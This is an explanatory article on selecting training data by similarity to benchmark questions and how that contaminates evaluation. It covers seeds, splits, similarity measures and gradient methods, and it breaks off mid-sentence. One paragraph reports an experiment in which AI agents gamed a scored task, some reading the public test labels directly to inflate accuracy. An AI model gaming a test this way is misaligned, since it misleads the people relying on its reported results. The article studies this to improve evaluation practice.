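# Retrieving training questions that resemble a held-out benchmark, and the contamination this can cause

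## What the practice is and why researchers use it

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Further training on questions with known answers makes it better at tasks such as mathematics or programming. Researchers often want to know whether training on one set of questions helps a model answer another. A common way to choose the training questions is to take a few examples, search a large collection for similar questions, and train on the results.

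A researcher might have a collection of 300,000 exam and competition questions and a benchmark (a fixed test) of 500. The researcher picks fifty examples of the kind of question the benchmark contains, retrieves the 1,000 most similar questions from the collection, trains a model on them, and scores it on the benchmark before and after. If the share of correct answers rises from 40% to 52%, the model may have learned methods that work on unfamiliar questions, as the researcher hoped. But some of the 1,000 may have been reworded test questions, or the search may have returned so many questions of the types most common in the benchmark that the model became good at this benchmark and little else. The researcher can't tell which of these happened from the score alone. These sizes are realistic. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) assembled about 265,000 tasks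 from mathematics, programming and general reasoning and trained models on selections of 1,000.

### Terms

The large collection is called the *pool*. A *seed question*, or seed, is a question used as a search query. For example, searching with a puzzle about seating eight people at a round table returns other puzzles about arrangements. Some papers, such as *LESSER* (2026), call the whole group of seeds a query set. A *held-out benchmark* is a set of test questions that the researcher keeps out of training and uses only for scoring.

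The search usually runs on *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text, and the model that produces it aims to give texts with related meaning nearby lists. The round-table puzzle should land close to one about threading beads on a bracelet and far from a question about photosynthesis. The lists are long: Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, used 1,024 numbers per text. To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, most researchers compute their *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

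$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and score 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and score 0.

*Transfer* is improvement on questions that differ from those in training. How much they differ matters a great deal, as Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, showed with 64 programming problems. For each original problem, which the model learned to solve in Python, they prepared four tests at growing distance:

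- the same problem, with the answer required in C++;
- the same computation under an entirely new story;
- a different problem from the same family of algorithms;
- a recent programming problem, chosen without regard to the original.

They then trained a small open model on the originals in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that pass the tests. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods at a point where each model solved about 70% of the originals. Fine-tuning had raised scores by 20 percentage points in C++, left them unchanged on the retold stories, and lowered them by 6 points on problems from the same family. Reinforcement learning had raised scores by 38 points in C++, 14 on the retold stories, 8 on problems from the same family,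 and 12 on the unrelated problems. With 64 problems per level, the smaller differences are rough, but even for one model and one set of problems, whether practice transfers clearly depends on the training method and the kind of problem tested.

*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their duplicates in training data. An *exact duplicate* is a training item that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting, such as a logic puzzle copied from a benchmark's files into a training set. A *semantic duplicate* is worded differently, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Contamination is *soft* when the duplicates are semantic. Both definitions of duplicates come from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), which gives an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. One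 MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, [3]]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model, includes a function documented as taking a list that may contain other lists and returning a flattened list of all the elements. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and reverses the result at the end, while the function in the training data calls itself on each inner list. The two share almost no code, but a model that has learned to write the function in the training data can solve the MBPP exercise.

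By this definition, the retold stories in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are semantic duplicates of the originals. The researchers created these pairs on purpose, so the 14-point gain is a finding about transfer across stories. If the same pairs had arisen by accident, with one story in the pool and the other in the benchmark, the gain would be contamination.

### One search, three purposes

*LESSER* breaks targeted selection into four steps: compute features, such as embeddings, for the pool and the seeds, compare the two, apply a selection rule to the resulting scores, and train on the selected items. The steps are the same for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and researchers with quite different aims use them.

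Some researchers want a model that is better at a given task. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) ranked a pool of about 270,000 instructions with responses, using a handful of examples of each target task, as few as nine for a reading comprehension test in nine languages. Training on the top-ranked 5% often gave better results than training on the whole pool. For this purpose a very close match is welcome, because training on an item that is nearly what users will ask makes the model more useful to them.

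For researchers who study transfer, the same match spoils the experiment, because they want to know what happens when training and test problems differ. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) controlled the difference by building the problems themselves. They combined two topics, probability and combinatorics, with two solution methods to make four groups of 500 problems. One method looks for a quantity that stays constant, and the other counts the same collection in two ways. Using each group in turn as the test, they compared a model trained on the same method in the other topic with one trained on the same topic with the other method. Across five small models, training on the same method gave scores that were 10.8 percentage points higher on average. The difference was 14.3 points in a second experiment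 with new topics and methods.

Searching by embedding would have ranked the less helpful problems first, because the same-topic problems had more similar embeddings than the same-method ones. In the second experiment, the average similarity to the nearest training problem was 0.727 for a shared topic and 0.544 for a shared method. Topic and method often go together in an ordinary pool, but the design separates them more cleanly, and a language model wrote the problems. Still, the same-method problems helped more than the same-topic ones in all 40 combinations of model and test group.

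The third purpose is to find contamination. The researcher uses the test items themselves as search queries and inspects the results, without having to train a model. In *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023) did this for eleven datasets. They matched each test item to its nearest training item by cosine similarity, then copied that item's label as the answer. For example, the test question "who heads the executive department of west virginia government" matched a training question about who heads the executive branch of the government. On AG News, where the task is to sort news stories into four topics, copying alone gave 89.8% accuracy, against 25.7% for random labels and 95.5% for a fully trained model. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun-like puzzles designed to be hard, copying did barely better than chance. A high score for copying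 does not prove that the test leaked, since two unrelated business stories also share a label, but it does show that a model can do well on such a test with little more than resemblance.

So the training question ranked closest to the benchmark may be the most useful one in the pool or the most compromising, and the similarity score does not show which. The two are especially hard to separate in competition mathematics. *What Should We Remove?* (2026), a study of how to clean training sets for reinforcement learning, points out that many collections grow from a small number of recurring templates, with changed numbers, reordered conditions or renamed variables. A filter strict enough to catch every disguised test question will also remove many problems that are merely related, which studies of transfer need. In code, the closest matches can include many of both kinds. In Spiesberger and colleagues'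 sample, about 40% of the 0.1% of training items closest to MBPP exercises were semantic duplicates.

### A short history

Training on the neighbours of a test case, meaning the training examples most similar to it, is an older idea than language models. Hardt and Sun trace it to statistical methods of the 1970s and to the "local learning" of Bottou and Vapnik, who in 1992 took a network that recognised handwritten digits and retrained its last layer, for each test image, on the most similar training images. In 2022, Lin, Tan and colleagues applied a version of this to multi-task language models in *Unsupervised Cross-Task Generalization via Retrieval Augmentation*. Their method, ReCross, takes a few examples of a new task without answers, finds similar items in the data on which the model has already trained, reorders them with a second model that estimates their usefulness, and briefly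 trains on the best. It beat methods without retrieval by 4 points over ten new tasks. In 2023, Hardt and Sun searched a far larger index, of 210 million text sequences, for neighbours of each test text. One training step on each of 50 neighbours cut a standard measure of prediction error by about 20%. Also in 2023, Kambhatla and colleagues used nearest neighbours to measure overlap between training and test data rather than to improve a model.

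In 2024, Xia and colleagues redefined similarity in terms of gradients, the directions in which training on an item would change the model's internal numbers. Their method picks pool items that would change the model in the same direction as the target examples. From 2025, researchers used larger pools and applied retrieval to more kinds of training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions for use in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while Hübotter and colleagues retrieved practice questions for reinforcement learning. In 2026, researchers have mostly looked for better features than embeddings. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), for example, compares texts by the parts of a model they activate.

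### Two ways for the result to mislead

Test content can reach the training set even when the official test file is kept out of the pool. Hardt and Sun built their index only from the training portion of a large text collection, yet about 4% of 10,000 random texts from the validation portion had a near-exact match in it. Such copies do limited harm in ordinary training because they are rare, but retrieval gathers them. Suppose a pool of 300,000 questions holds 100 duplicates of test items. A random draw of 1,000 questions will most likely contain none of them, while a search for 1,000 questions like those in the benchmark could return nearly all 100, making them about a tenth of the training set.

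The other risk remains even after every duplicate is removed. The seeds reflect the benchmark's topics, difficulty, answer format and preferred methods, and a training set chosen to resemble the seeds reflects them too. *DeGMatch* (2026) selected 10,000 worked solutions for training separately for each of five exam and competition benchmarks. The average overlap between two of these sets was 0.15, measured as the number of solutions in both sets divided by the number in either. At that overlap, two sets share about 2,600 solutions, so roughly three quarters of each training set depended on which benchmark the researchers were targeting.

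Training on such a set may improve a model's benchmark score without improving its performance elsewhere, and may even make that performance worse. *DAiSy* (2026), which presents a method for selecting pretraining text during training, lists overfitting and a marked loss in what the model learns from general web text as dangers of task-based targets. Broader abilities can suffer even when researchers take care to avoid contamination. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* used only the benchmarks' training questions as seeds and filtered the pool against their test questions, but the resulting models still led on the targeted benchmarks at the expense of broader abilities.

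## Choosing the seed questions

The choice of seeds decides how much of the benchmark finds its way into the training set. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, state the task formally. From a pool $\mathcal{D}$, the researcher wants the set $S$ of $B$ items that leaves the trained model with the lowest expected error on the target task:

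$$S^{*} = \arg\min_{S \subseteq \mathcal{D},\ |S| = B} \ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[\ell(\theta_S; z)]$$

Here $\theta_S$ is the model after training on $S$, $\ell$ measures its error on one question $z$, and $P$ is the distribution from which the task's questions come. No one can average over every question the task might contain, so researchers average over $M$ seeds $q_1, \dots, q_M$ instead:

$$\hat{S} = \arg\min_{S \subseteq \mathcal{D},\ |S| = B} \ \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\theta_S; q_j)$$

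Even this would require training a model on every possible set, so similarity search is used as a substitute that takes less compute. Seeds can reasonably stand in for $P$ when they are a fair sample from it, but researchers mean different things by $P$. If the goal is a higher benchmark score, $P$ can be the source of that benchmark's questions. Researchers who study transfer care about a skill, such as combinatorics, and the benchmark contains only the questions one group of authors chose to represent it.

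### Five kinds of seed

The table runs from the seeds closest to the test to the most distant.

| Seeds | What enters the selection | What a later gain can show |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions themselves | The subject and wording of every scored question | The model can prepare for a known list of questions |
| A random half of the benchmark, with the other half for scoring | The benchmark's topics, format and difficulty | The model does better on new questions from the same benchmark |
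| The official training split | Nearly the same as a random half, if the benchmark's makers divided it at random | The same, if the two splits share no near-copies |
| Other benchmarks of the same skill | The skill as other test-writers understand it, with any conventions they share | The gain carries over from one benchmark to another |
| A written description of the skill | Whatever its author knows and chooses to mention | Knowing the skill is enough to find useful practice, if the author has not studied the benchmark |

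Test questions are legitimate seeds when the aim is to do well on exactly those questions, as in the practice sets that Hübotter and colleagues retrieved. They are the worst choice for a study of transfer, because using them as seeds means the benchmark is no longer fully held out.

Researchers use whatever seed questions are available. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected training data for seven tests. They used 285 development questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and 500 training questions for SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they had only the eight worked examples that usually go into the prompt. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has no training split, so they took 16 problems as seeds and scored models on the other 148.

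Seeds from an official training split should still be checked against the test questions, even though such a split looks like the safest source. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* took its seeds from training and validation splits and describes them as "by construction independent" of the test questions. But splitting a dataset guarantees only that no question is in both sets, and two questions about the same passage can still end up in different sets. The researchers also looked for shared runs of 13 words, which would catch copied text but not a reworded question. For XWinograd, a multilingual set of pronoun puzzles, they used all the non-English items as seeds, and a translated puzzle shares no 13-word run with its original.

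Taking seeds from other benchmarks makes a gain more convincing but a failure harder to interpret. Ivison and colleagues tried seeds from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult requests to chatbots. In one pool, the resulting model averaged 50.4 over the seven tests, almost level with the 50.9 from the tests' own seeds. In another pool, with a newer model, the Arena Hard seeds gave an average of 67.3, compared with 76.1 from the tests' own seeds and 74.7 from a random selection balanced across sources. Reading comprehension fell most, with a SQuAD score of 66.3 instead of 90.2, while the score on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot requests, rose from 80.2 to 84.5. If a researcher had used only the Arena Hard seeds in the second pool, the low reading scores would have looked like a failure of transfer, even though the choice of seeds caused them. Seeds from another reading test would probably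 have done better.

A written description passes on the least about the benchmark, but it can easily be too coarse. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* includes a related experiment in which the seeds were samples from a whole domain, and few people would have guessed from the domains' names which would help most. Without any selection, the model averaged 56.0 on ten standard benchmarks. Selecting web text that resembled GitHub code lowered the average to 52.3, and selecting text that resembled Wikipedia left it at 55.9. Selecting text that resembled a set of generated mathematics exercises raised it to 60.4, even though the ten benchmarks mostly test general knowledge, common sense and language.

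A description also leaks whatever its author remembers of the benchmark. The same applies when a language model writes seeds from a description. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write 420 test questions and compared them with three public benchmarks. One question, about the largest desert in the world, matched a benchmark question word for word, and four others shared a template or topic with one. The risk is small at that rate, but researchers should still compare such seeds with the benchmark before searching.

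### Why the query should contain only the question

Many methods embed more than the question. Nayak and colleagues define each seed as a question with its answer, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* joins the question, the answer and any explanatory text into one document before embedding it. The method in *LESSER* requires answers. In fine-tuning, it computes a seed's features from the model's error on the correct response. In reinforcement learning, it computes them from the rewards for the model's attempts, which a person or program has to check.

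Suppose a test question asks how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if two of them refuse to sit together. A search using the question's text will tend to find other seating puzzles. The solution counts all 5,040 arrangements and subtracts the 1,440 in which the two are neighbours. If the researcher embeds the solution as well, the search can also find problems about passwords or committees that are solved by the same kind of subtraction. But finding the right method is a large part of what the question tests, and the researcher has now used the answer key to choose the model's training questions. Goudarzi and colleagues found that a shared method helps more than a shared topic, which suggests that embedding the solution could give the model a large advantage.

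Ivison and colleagues measured how much the answers contribute. For each of their seven tests they selected 10,000 items from a pool of 200,000, using different parts of each text for the embedding:

| Text used for the embedding | Average score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | 46.4 |
| Answer only | 45.1 |
| Question only | 43.2 |
| None (balanced random selection) | 42.2 |

Searching by question alone gained one point over random selection, and adding the answers gained another three. Searching by answers alone worked well, even though the answer to a multiple-choice question is often a single letter. A letter carries no information about the topic, so for those tests the search was presumably matching the form of the answers.

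Their seeds were not among the scored questions, so no test answers leaked. Seeds from a training split or a separate half don't leak test answers either, and embedding their answers mainly ties the selection more closely to the benchmark's format. If the seeds are test questions, however, embedding their answers lets the answer key influence which training questions are selected. A researcher who wants to study transfer should therefore embed only the question text, even though this makes the search weaker.

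### Splitting the benchmark in half

If a benchmark has no training split, some of its own questions can serve as seeds. Suppose it has 500 questions. The researcher randomly splits them into halves A and B, uses A to search the pool, trains on the 1,000 best matches, and scores the model only on B.

This design assumes that the questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely, so knowing which half a question is in tells you nothing else about it. If they are, the search is no more likely to return matches for the 250 questions in B than for 250 others that the same authors might have written. The score on B then estimates how the model would do on new questions of that kind.

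Scoring on only half the benchmark makes the score less precise. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a score on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, which is 2.2 percentage points for 500 questions and 3.2 for 250. The researcher can recover much of the lost precision by swapping the halves, training a second model and averaging the two scores.

Even with the split, the seeds in A pass the benchmark's character on to the training set, which can raise scores on unseen questions from the same benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the copied half and to 87.3% on the other half, which the model had not seen. On a related benchmark of detective puzzles, used as a control, accuracy stayed at about 28%. This is only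 weak evidence against wider improvement, because the model was close to guessing there from the start.

A large gap between the model's gains on the two halves suggests that test questions leaked from A, but a small gap does not rule this out. In the MuSR experiment, the training set consisted of copies of A, yet the halves ended only 0.6 points apart. The gap was much larger on MBPP, where copying half of the exercises raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 on the other.

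### Near-copies on both sides of the split

Shuffling also fails to protect half B if the benchmark contains near-copies of its own questions. If a question in A has a near-copy in B, searching with the question in A can return a semantic duplicate of both, and the near-copy in B counts towards the model's score. A random split puts two near-copies in different halves about half the time. With six versions of a question, the chance that both halves contain at least one is 31 in 32.

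Some benchmarks have many such twins. Margalit and colleagues embedded the questions of three benchmarks and found, for each question, the most similar other question in the same benchmark:

| Benchmark | Questions | Median similarity to nearest neighbour | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.641 | 0.985 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.628 | 0.745 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 0.522 | 0.807 |

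About 700 MMLU questions, or one in twenty, have a neighbour at a similarity of 0.985 or more. Splitting the benchmark randomly in half would separate roughly 350 of these from their nearest neighbour. Margalit and colleagues attribute the high figure to nearly identical items in overlapping subjects. They compared questions without their answer options, so some of the matches may be false positives. Two questions can both begin "Which of the following is true?" and have nothing else in common.

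Questions can also share a source without sharing their wording. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses a numerical prediction task to show how a shared source can help a model. Each result is the sum of a part that a model can learn from the data, an offset that is the same for every item from one source, and noise. A model can predict the offset by averaging earlier results from that source, but this only works when the same sources appear in training and test data. Exam papers and question templates could have the same effect in a benchmark, if the questions from one paper share a convention or a recurring trick.

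The remedy is to form clusters first and then split by cluster:

1. Link two questions if their similarity exceeds a threshold, or if they share a template, passage or exam paper.
2. Treat each connected group of questions as one cluster.
3. Assign whole clusters at random to A or B.
4. For each question in B, find the nearest question in A, and read the closest pairs.

If the threshold is too high, reworded versions of the same question end up in different clusters. If it is too low, chains of loosely related questions merge, and whole topics end up on one side of the split. The score on B then measures transfer to new topics, which may be worth knowing but is not the intended measurement.

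Clusters are also the right unit for judging precision. Margalit and colleagues' models wrote 420 questions, but a human reader found only 346 distinct tasks among them, with the most repetition among logic and reasoning questions. A margin of error that treats all 420 questions as independent will be too narrow.

### Evaluation-aware and evaluation-blind targeting

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, by researchers at Apple, distinguishes two ways to choose seeds. In *evaluation-aware* targeting, the seeds come from the training splits of the benchmarks used to score the model, with equal numbers from each. One benchmark, Lambada, had only a test set, so the researchers used a third of it for seeds and scored the model on the rest. In *evaluation-blind* targeting, the seeds come from many other benchmarks, and the researchers do not adjust the method in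 response to the scores, because that would make the targeting evaluation-aware.

They checked the integrity of the evaluation-aware policy by running it once with seeds from the training splits, which gave an average score of 62.3, and once with seeds from the test sets, which gave 62.4. In a separate comparison, removing text that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average from 62.5 to 62.3. They conclude that the method works "without test set leakage".

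The result supports a narrower claim, that the method does not need the test questions as seeds. Training questions provide almost the same information about the distribution of a benchmark's topics, question lengths, and answer formats. If the gain comes from matching that distribution, the two kinds of seed should give equal scores, as they did. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a broad improvement from one specific to these benchmarks.

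It also doesn't show that the selected text was free of reworded test questions, because the researchers looked only for matching runs of words. Any single seed also has little effect in this method, which trains a simple classifier on over 14,000 seeds and uses it to keep the top tenth of a web-sized pool. A search for the 1,000 questions closest to a few hundred seeds depends much more on which seeds are chosen, so the finding may not apply there.

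Their evaluation-blind models, which used seeds from 39 other benchmarks, are more informative. In longer training runs, these models averaged 65.0 on the ten benchmarks, compared with 63.3 without selection and 66.5 with seeds from the ten benchmarks' own training splits. So about half of the 3.2-point gain didn't require seeds from the benchmarks used for evaluation. In a second pool, the share was about two thirds (1.7 of 2.6 points). These shares are rough because the two sets of seeds also differ in size and variety, but the rest of the gain plausibly came from knowing which benchmarks would be used.

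### Using up the held-out set

The ban on adjusting the method matters because a researcher learns something about the test from every score. Suppose a researcher tries twenty versions of the retriever, with different embedding models, numbers of seeds and cut-offs, and scores each resulting model on the 250 questions in half B. If every model has a true accuracy of 50%, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and the best of the twenty would score about 56% on average if their errors were independent. The models share some errors because they all answer the same questions, so the real inflation is smaller, but it grows with every version the researcher tries. The best version may also have scored highest because it retrieved pool items that happen to suit the questions in B. In that case, information about B has influenced the selection even though none of the seeds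 came from B.

This is an old problem in statistics. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) cites work by Varma and Simon, who showed that if you use a performance estimate to tune a classifier and then report that same estimate, the result is optimistic. Prasad and colleagues built an extreme case in which the data are random numbers and the labels are coin flips, so no legitimate method can beat 50%. They asked AI agents to raise the score on a public test set and let them check that score as often as they liked. In the runs judges classed as cheating, accuracy was typically 25 points higher on the public set than on a hidden one. Some agents had read the public labels directly, so repeated scoring does not explain the whole gap.

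A method can depend on a benchmark in this way without using any seeds from it. DCLM-Baseline, a web-text filter that the Apple researchers used for comparison, was trained on forum explanations and instruction data as examples of good text. Its makers chose those examples by testing candidates against benchmarks.

Splitting the benchmark into three parts solves the problem. The researcher takes seed questions from part A, tunes the retriever on part B as often as needed, and scores the final model once on part C. With a 500-question benchmark, part C has about 167 questions, which gives the final score a standard error of 3.9 points. If the benchmark is small, it may be better to tune the retriever on a different benchmark.

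## Measuring how similar two questions are

After choosing the seeds, the researcher has to decide what counts as similar. Two questions can share wording, a topic, a solution method, or an effect on a model during training. A pool item can be close to a seed in one of these ways and far from it in another, so the choice of measure largely determines which kind of transfer a study tests.

### One seed and three candidates

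The seating puzzle can serve as the seed again: "How many ways can eight people sit at a round table if two of them refuse to sit together?" Suppose the pool contains three candidates:

- The ten-person puzzle has the same wording with another number: "How many ways can ten people sit at a round table if two of them refuse to sit together?"
- The password puzzle has the same method in another story: "How many passwords use the digits 1 to 7 once each and keep 1 and 2 apart?"
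- The alternating puzzle has the same topic and another method: "How many ways can four men and four women sit at a round table if men and women alternate?"

The password puzzle leads to the same subtraction as the seed, 5,040 − 1,440 = 3,600, because seven digits have 5,040 orders and the digits 1 and 2 are neighbours in 1,440 of them. To solve the seed, a model that can solve the password puzzle must also treat rotations of the round table as the same arrangement. The alternating puzzle needs no subtraction. The men can sit in 6 ways and the women can fill the gaps in 24, for a total of 6 × 24 = 144.

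### Word overlap

The simplest measures count shared *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The *Jaccard index* divides the number of distinct n-grams that two texts share by the number that occur in either:

$$J(a,b) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of n-grams in the two texts. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the three candidates compare with the seed as follows:

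| Candidate | Words shared, out of all words in either | Jaccard, single words | Jaccard, three-word runs | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-person puzzle | 17 of 19 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 14 words |
| Alternating puzzle | 10 of 23 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 6 words |
| Password puzzle | 3 of 30 | 0.10 | 0 | 2 words |

The password puzzle ranks last on every measure and shares only the words "how", "many" and "to" with the seed. A filter that flags 13 shared words in a row would catch the ten-person puzzle but miss the other two.

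*TF-IDF*, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. The weight of word $t$ in question $d$ is

$$w(t,d) = \mathrm{tf}(t,d) \cdot \log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(t)}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the question, $N$ is the number of questions in the pool, and $\mathrm{df}$ is the number of questions that contain the word. With natural logarithms, a word found in half of all questions has a weight of 0.7 and a word found in one question in a thousand has a weight of 6.9. Each question becomes a list of such weights, and the researcher compares the lists by cosine similarity. In a pool of mathematics problems, this would push the password puzzle's score close to zero. The alternating puzzle would keep much of its score, because "round" and "table" are uncommon.

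These measures need no language model and run quickly on an ordinary computer. They fail when a small difference in wording changes a question's meaning. Margalit and colleagues found that "Who won the 2024 United States presidential election?" had a TF-IDF similarity of 0.84 to a benchmark question about the 2032 election. The benchmark includes the 2032 question because no one can answer it.

Small details of a formula can matter a lot. Margalit and colleagues also used an *edit ratio*, which scores two texts from 0 to 100 by how few changes turn one into the other. Their first version ignored words outside the overlap, so a short question scored 100 whenever a longer one contained all its words. This version matched a puzzle about the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 to the sum 8 + 8 ÷ 2 + 2, and raised the number of apparent copies of MMLU questions from 1 to 17.

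### Sentence embeddings

Embeddings can match questions that share few words. The test-writing models in Margalit and colleagues' study wrote "What causes seasons on Earth?", and MMLU has "Earth's seasons are caused by which of the following?" The pair's edit ratio was only 68, but the cosine similarity of their embeddings was 0.89, the highest between any of the 420 questions and an MMLU question.

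Most of the computation goes into running the embedding model once over each text. Spiesberger and colleagues took about two days on eight high-end graphics processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text with a model of 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A pool of 300,000 questions is far smaller, and the researcher can reuse its embeddings for any number of seeds.

Embeddings are much better at recognising a problem in new words than at recognising a shared solution. Deng, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPRet*, measured both abilities on problems from programming contests. In one task, the query was a simplified version of a problem, and the embedding model had to find the full text. In the other, the query was a problem that contestants had called a repeat of an earlier one, and the model had to find its partner among about 10,900 problems. Experienced programmers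 had checked the pairs and sorted them into three levels:

- in an exact match, a program that solves one problem also solves the other, unchanged;
- in a near match, the program needs only small edits that someone unfamiliar with the second problem could make;
- in a method match, the core idea is the same but the programs differ in details.

Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the right problem appears nearer the top of the first ten results. One widely used general model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, scored 78 at finding the full text and 36 at finding the repeat. A newer model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, scored 89 and 57 on the same two tasks.

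Training an embedding model for the purpose helps. Deng and colleagues first trained Qwen3-Embedding-4B to match problems with programs that solve them, then trained it on about 500 pairs of repeats and 7,600 pairs of simplified and full texts. Each training example combined a problem $x$, a true match $x^{+}$ and a problem $x^{-}$ that looked similar but wasn't a match. The model learned to reduce

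$$\max\left(0,\ \cos(x, x^{-}) - \cos(x, x^{+}) + \alpha\right)$$

which reaches zero once the true match is closer than the false one by at least the margin $\alpha$. The score for finding repeats rose from 57 to 74. The improvement came from the second stage, since the first stage alone had lowered the score to 41. A retriever that is good at linking problems to programs may therefore be poor at linking problems to each other.

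A general embedding model would most likely rank the ten-person puzzle as most similar to the seating seed, followed by the alternating puzzle and then the password puzzle. Ranking by word overlap gives the same order, and embeddings also favoured topic over method in Goudarzi and colleagues' problems. A researcher testing whether a method transfers between topics would therefore miss the password puzzle, the most relevant of the three.

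### Hidden states of the model to be trained

An alternative is to take the representation from the model that the researcher is about to train. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it computes a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. RDS+, a measure that Ivison and colleagues introduced, averages these lists with more weight on later tokens. For a text of $L$ tokens with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_L$, the representation is

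$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

With three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens are more informative because the model processes the text from left to right, so only the last hidden state reflects all of it. The researcher then compares the weighted averages by cosine similarity.

RDS+ runs the full model once over each pool item, which takes more compute than a typical embedding model because the full model is usually larger. The advantage is that the representation comes from the model being trained. But hidden states reflect whatever the model uses to predict text, including format, language and style. They also don't measure what the model still has to learn, so two questions can have similar hidden states even when the model already answers one correctly and fails on the other.

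### Gradients

Gradient measures start from what training on an item would do to the model. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $L_q(\theta)$ its *loss* on seed $q$, a number that is larger when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The gradient $\nabla L_q(\theta)$ lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. One training step on pool item $p$ moves the parameters against the gradient of that item's loss:

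$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, \nabla L_p(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. For a small step, the loss on the seed changes almost linearly, so

$$L_q(\theta') - L_q(\theta) \approx \nabla L_q(\theta) \cdot (\theta' - \theta)$$

Substituting the step into the right-hand side gives the result on which the measure rests:

$$L_q(\theta') - L_q(\theta) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_q(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_p(\theta)$$

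If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, training on $p$ should lower the loss on $q$. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the gradient for $q$ is (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.01. If the gradient for $p$ is (1, 1), the dot product is 3, so one training step on $p$ should lower the loss on $q$ by 0.03. A gradient of (1, −2) for $p$ gives 0, so the step should make no difference, and a gradient of (−1, 0) gives −2, so the step should raise the loss by 0.02.

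LESS, the method of Xia and colleagues, adapts this formula to the way people actually train language models. Gradients vary in size with the length of the text, so it uses cosine similarity instead of the plain product. Most training uses Adam, a procedure that rescales each parameter's step according to past gradients, so LESS replaces the pool item's gradient with the step $\Gamma$ that Adam would take. And because gradients change as the model learns, it adds up the similarity over $T$ saved versions of the model:

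$$\mathrm{Inf}(q,p) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\eta_t \cos\left(\nabla L_q(\theta_t),\ \Gamma(\theta_t; p)\right)$$

The weight $\bar\eta_t$ is the average learning rate around version $t$. To get the versions, Nayak and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 random pool items for four rounds and saved it after each round. Full gradients are too large to store for every item, so they computed gradients only for a set of small added matrices. They then compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients.

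This takes a lot of computing: *LESSER* estimates that LESS needs 56 hours on one graphics processor to process 197,196 items for a model with 7 billion parameters. A smaller model can sometimes choose the data instead. Nayak and colleagues tested this with small models choosing data for Llama 2 7B. Data chosen by two models of about 135 million parameters worked at least as well as randomly selected data on all five tasks, but data chosen by a third, with 160 million parameters, worked no better than randomly selected data on several.

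The formula predicts only the effect of one small training step, while real training takes many steps on many items. LESS also selected shorter texts than RDS+ or embeddings on every task Nayak and colleagues tried, so text length may explain part of any difference between models trained on the selected texts.

For the seating seed, the ranking would depend on which mistake the model makes. If it counts round-table arrangements correctly but doesn't subtract the forbidden ones, the password puzzle could well rank above the alternating puzzle, because it would correct the same mistake. If the model subtracts correctly but treats a round table as a row, the alternating puzzle may help more.

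### A cheaper gradient

*LESSER*, published in October 2026, computes the gradient only for the model's last layer, the matrix $W$ that turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This part of the gradient has a simple form:

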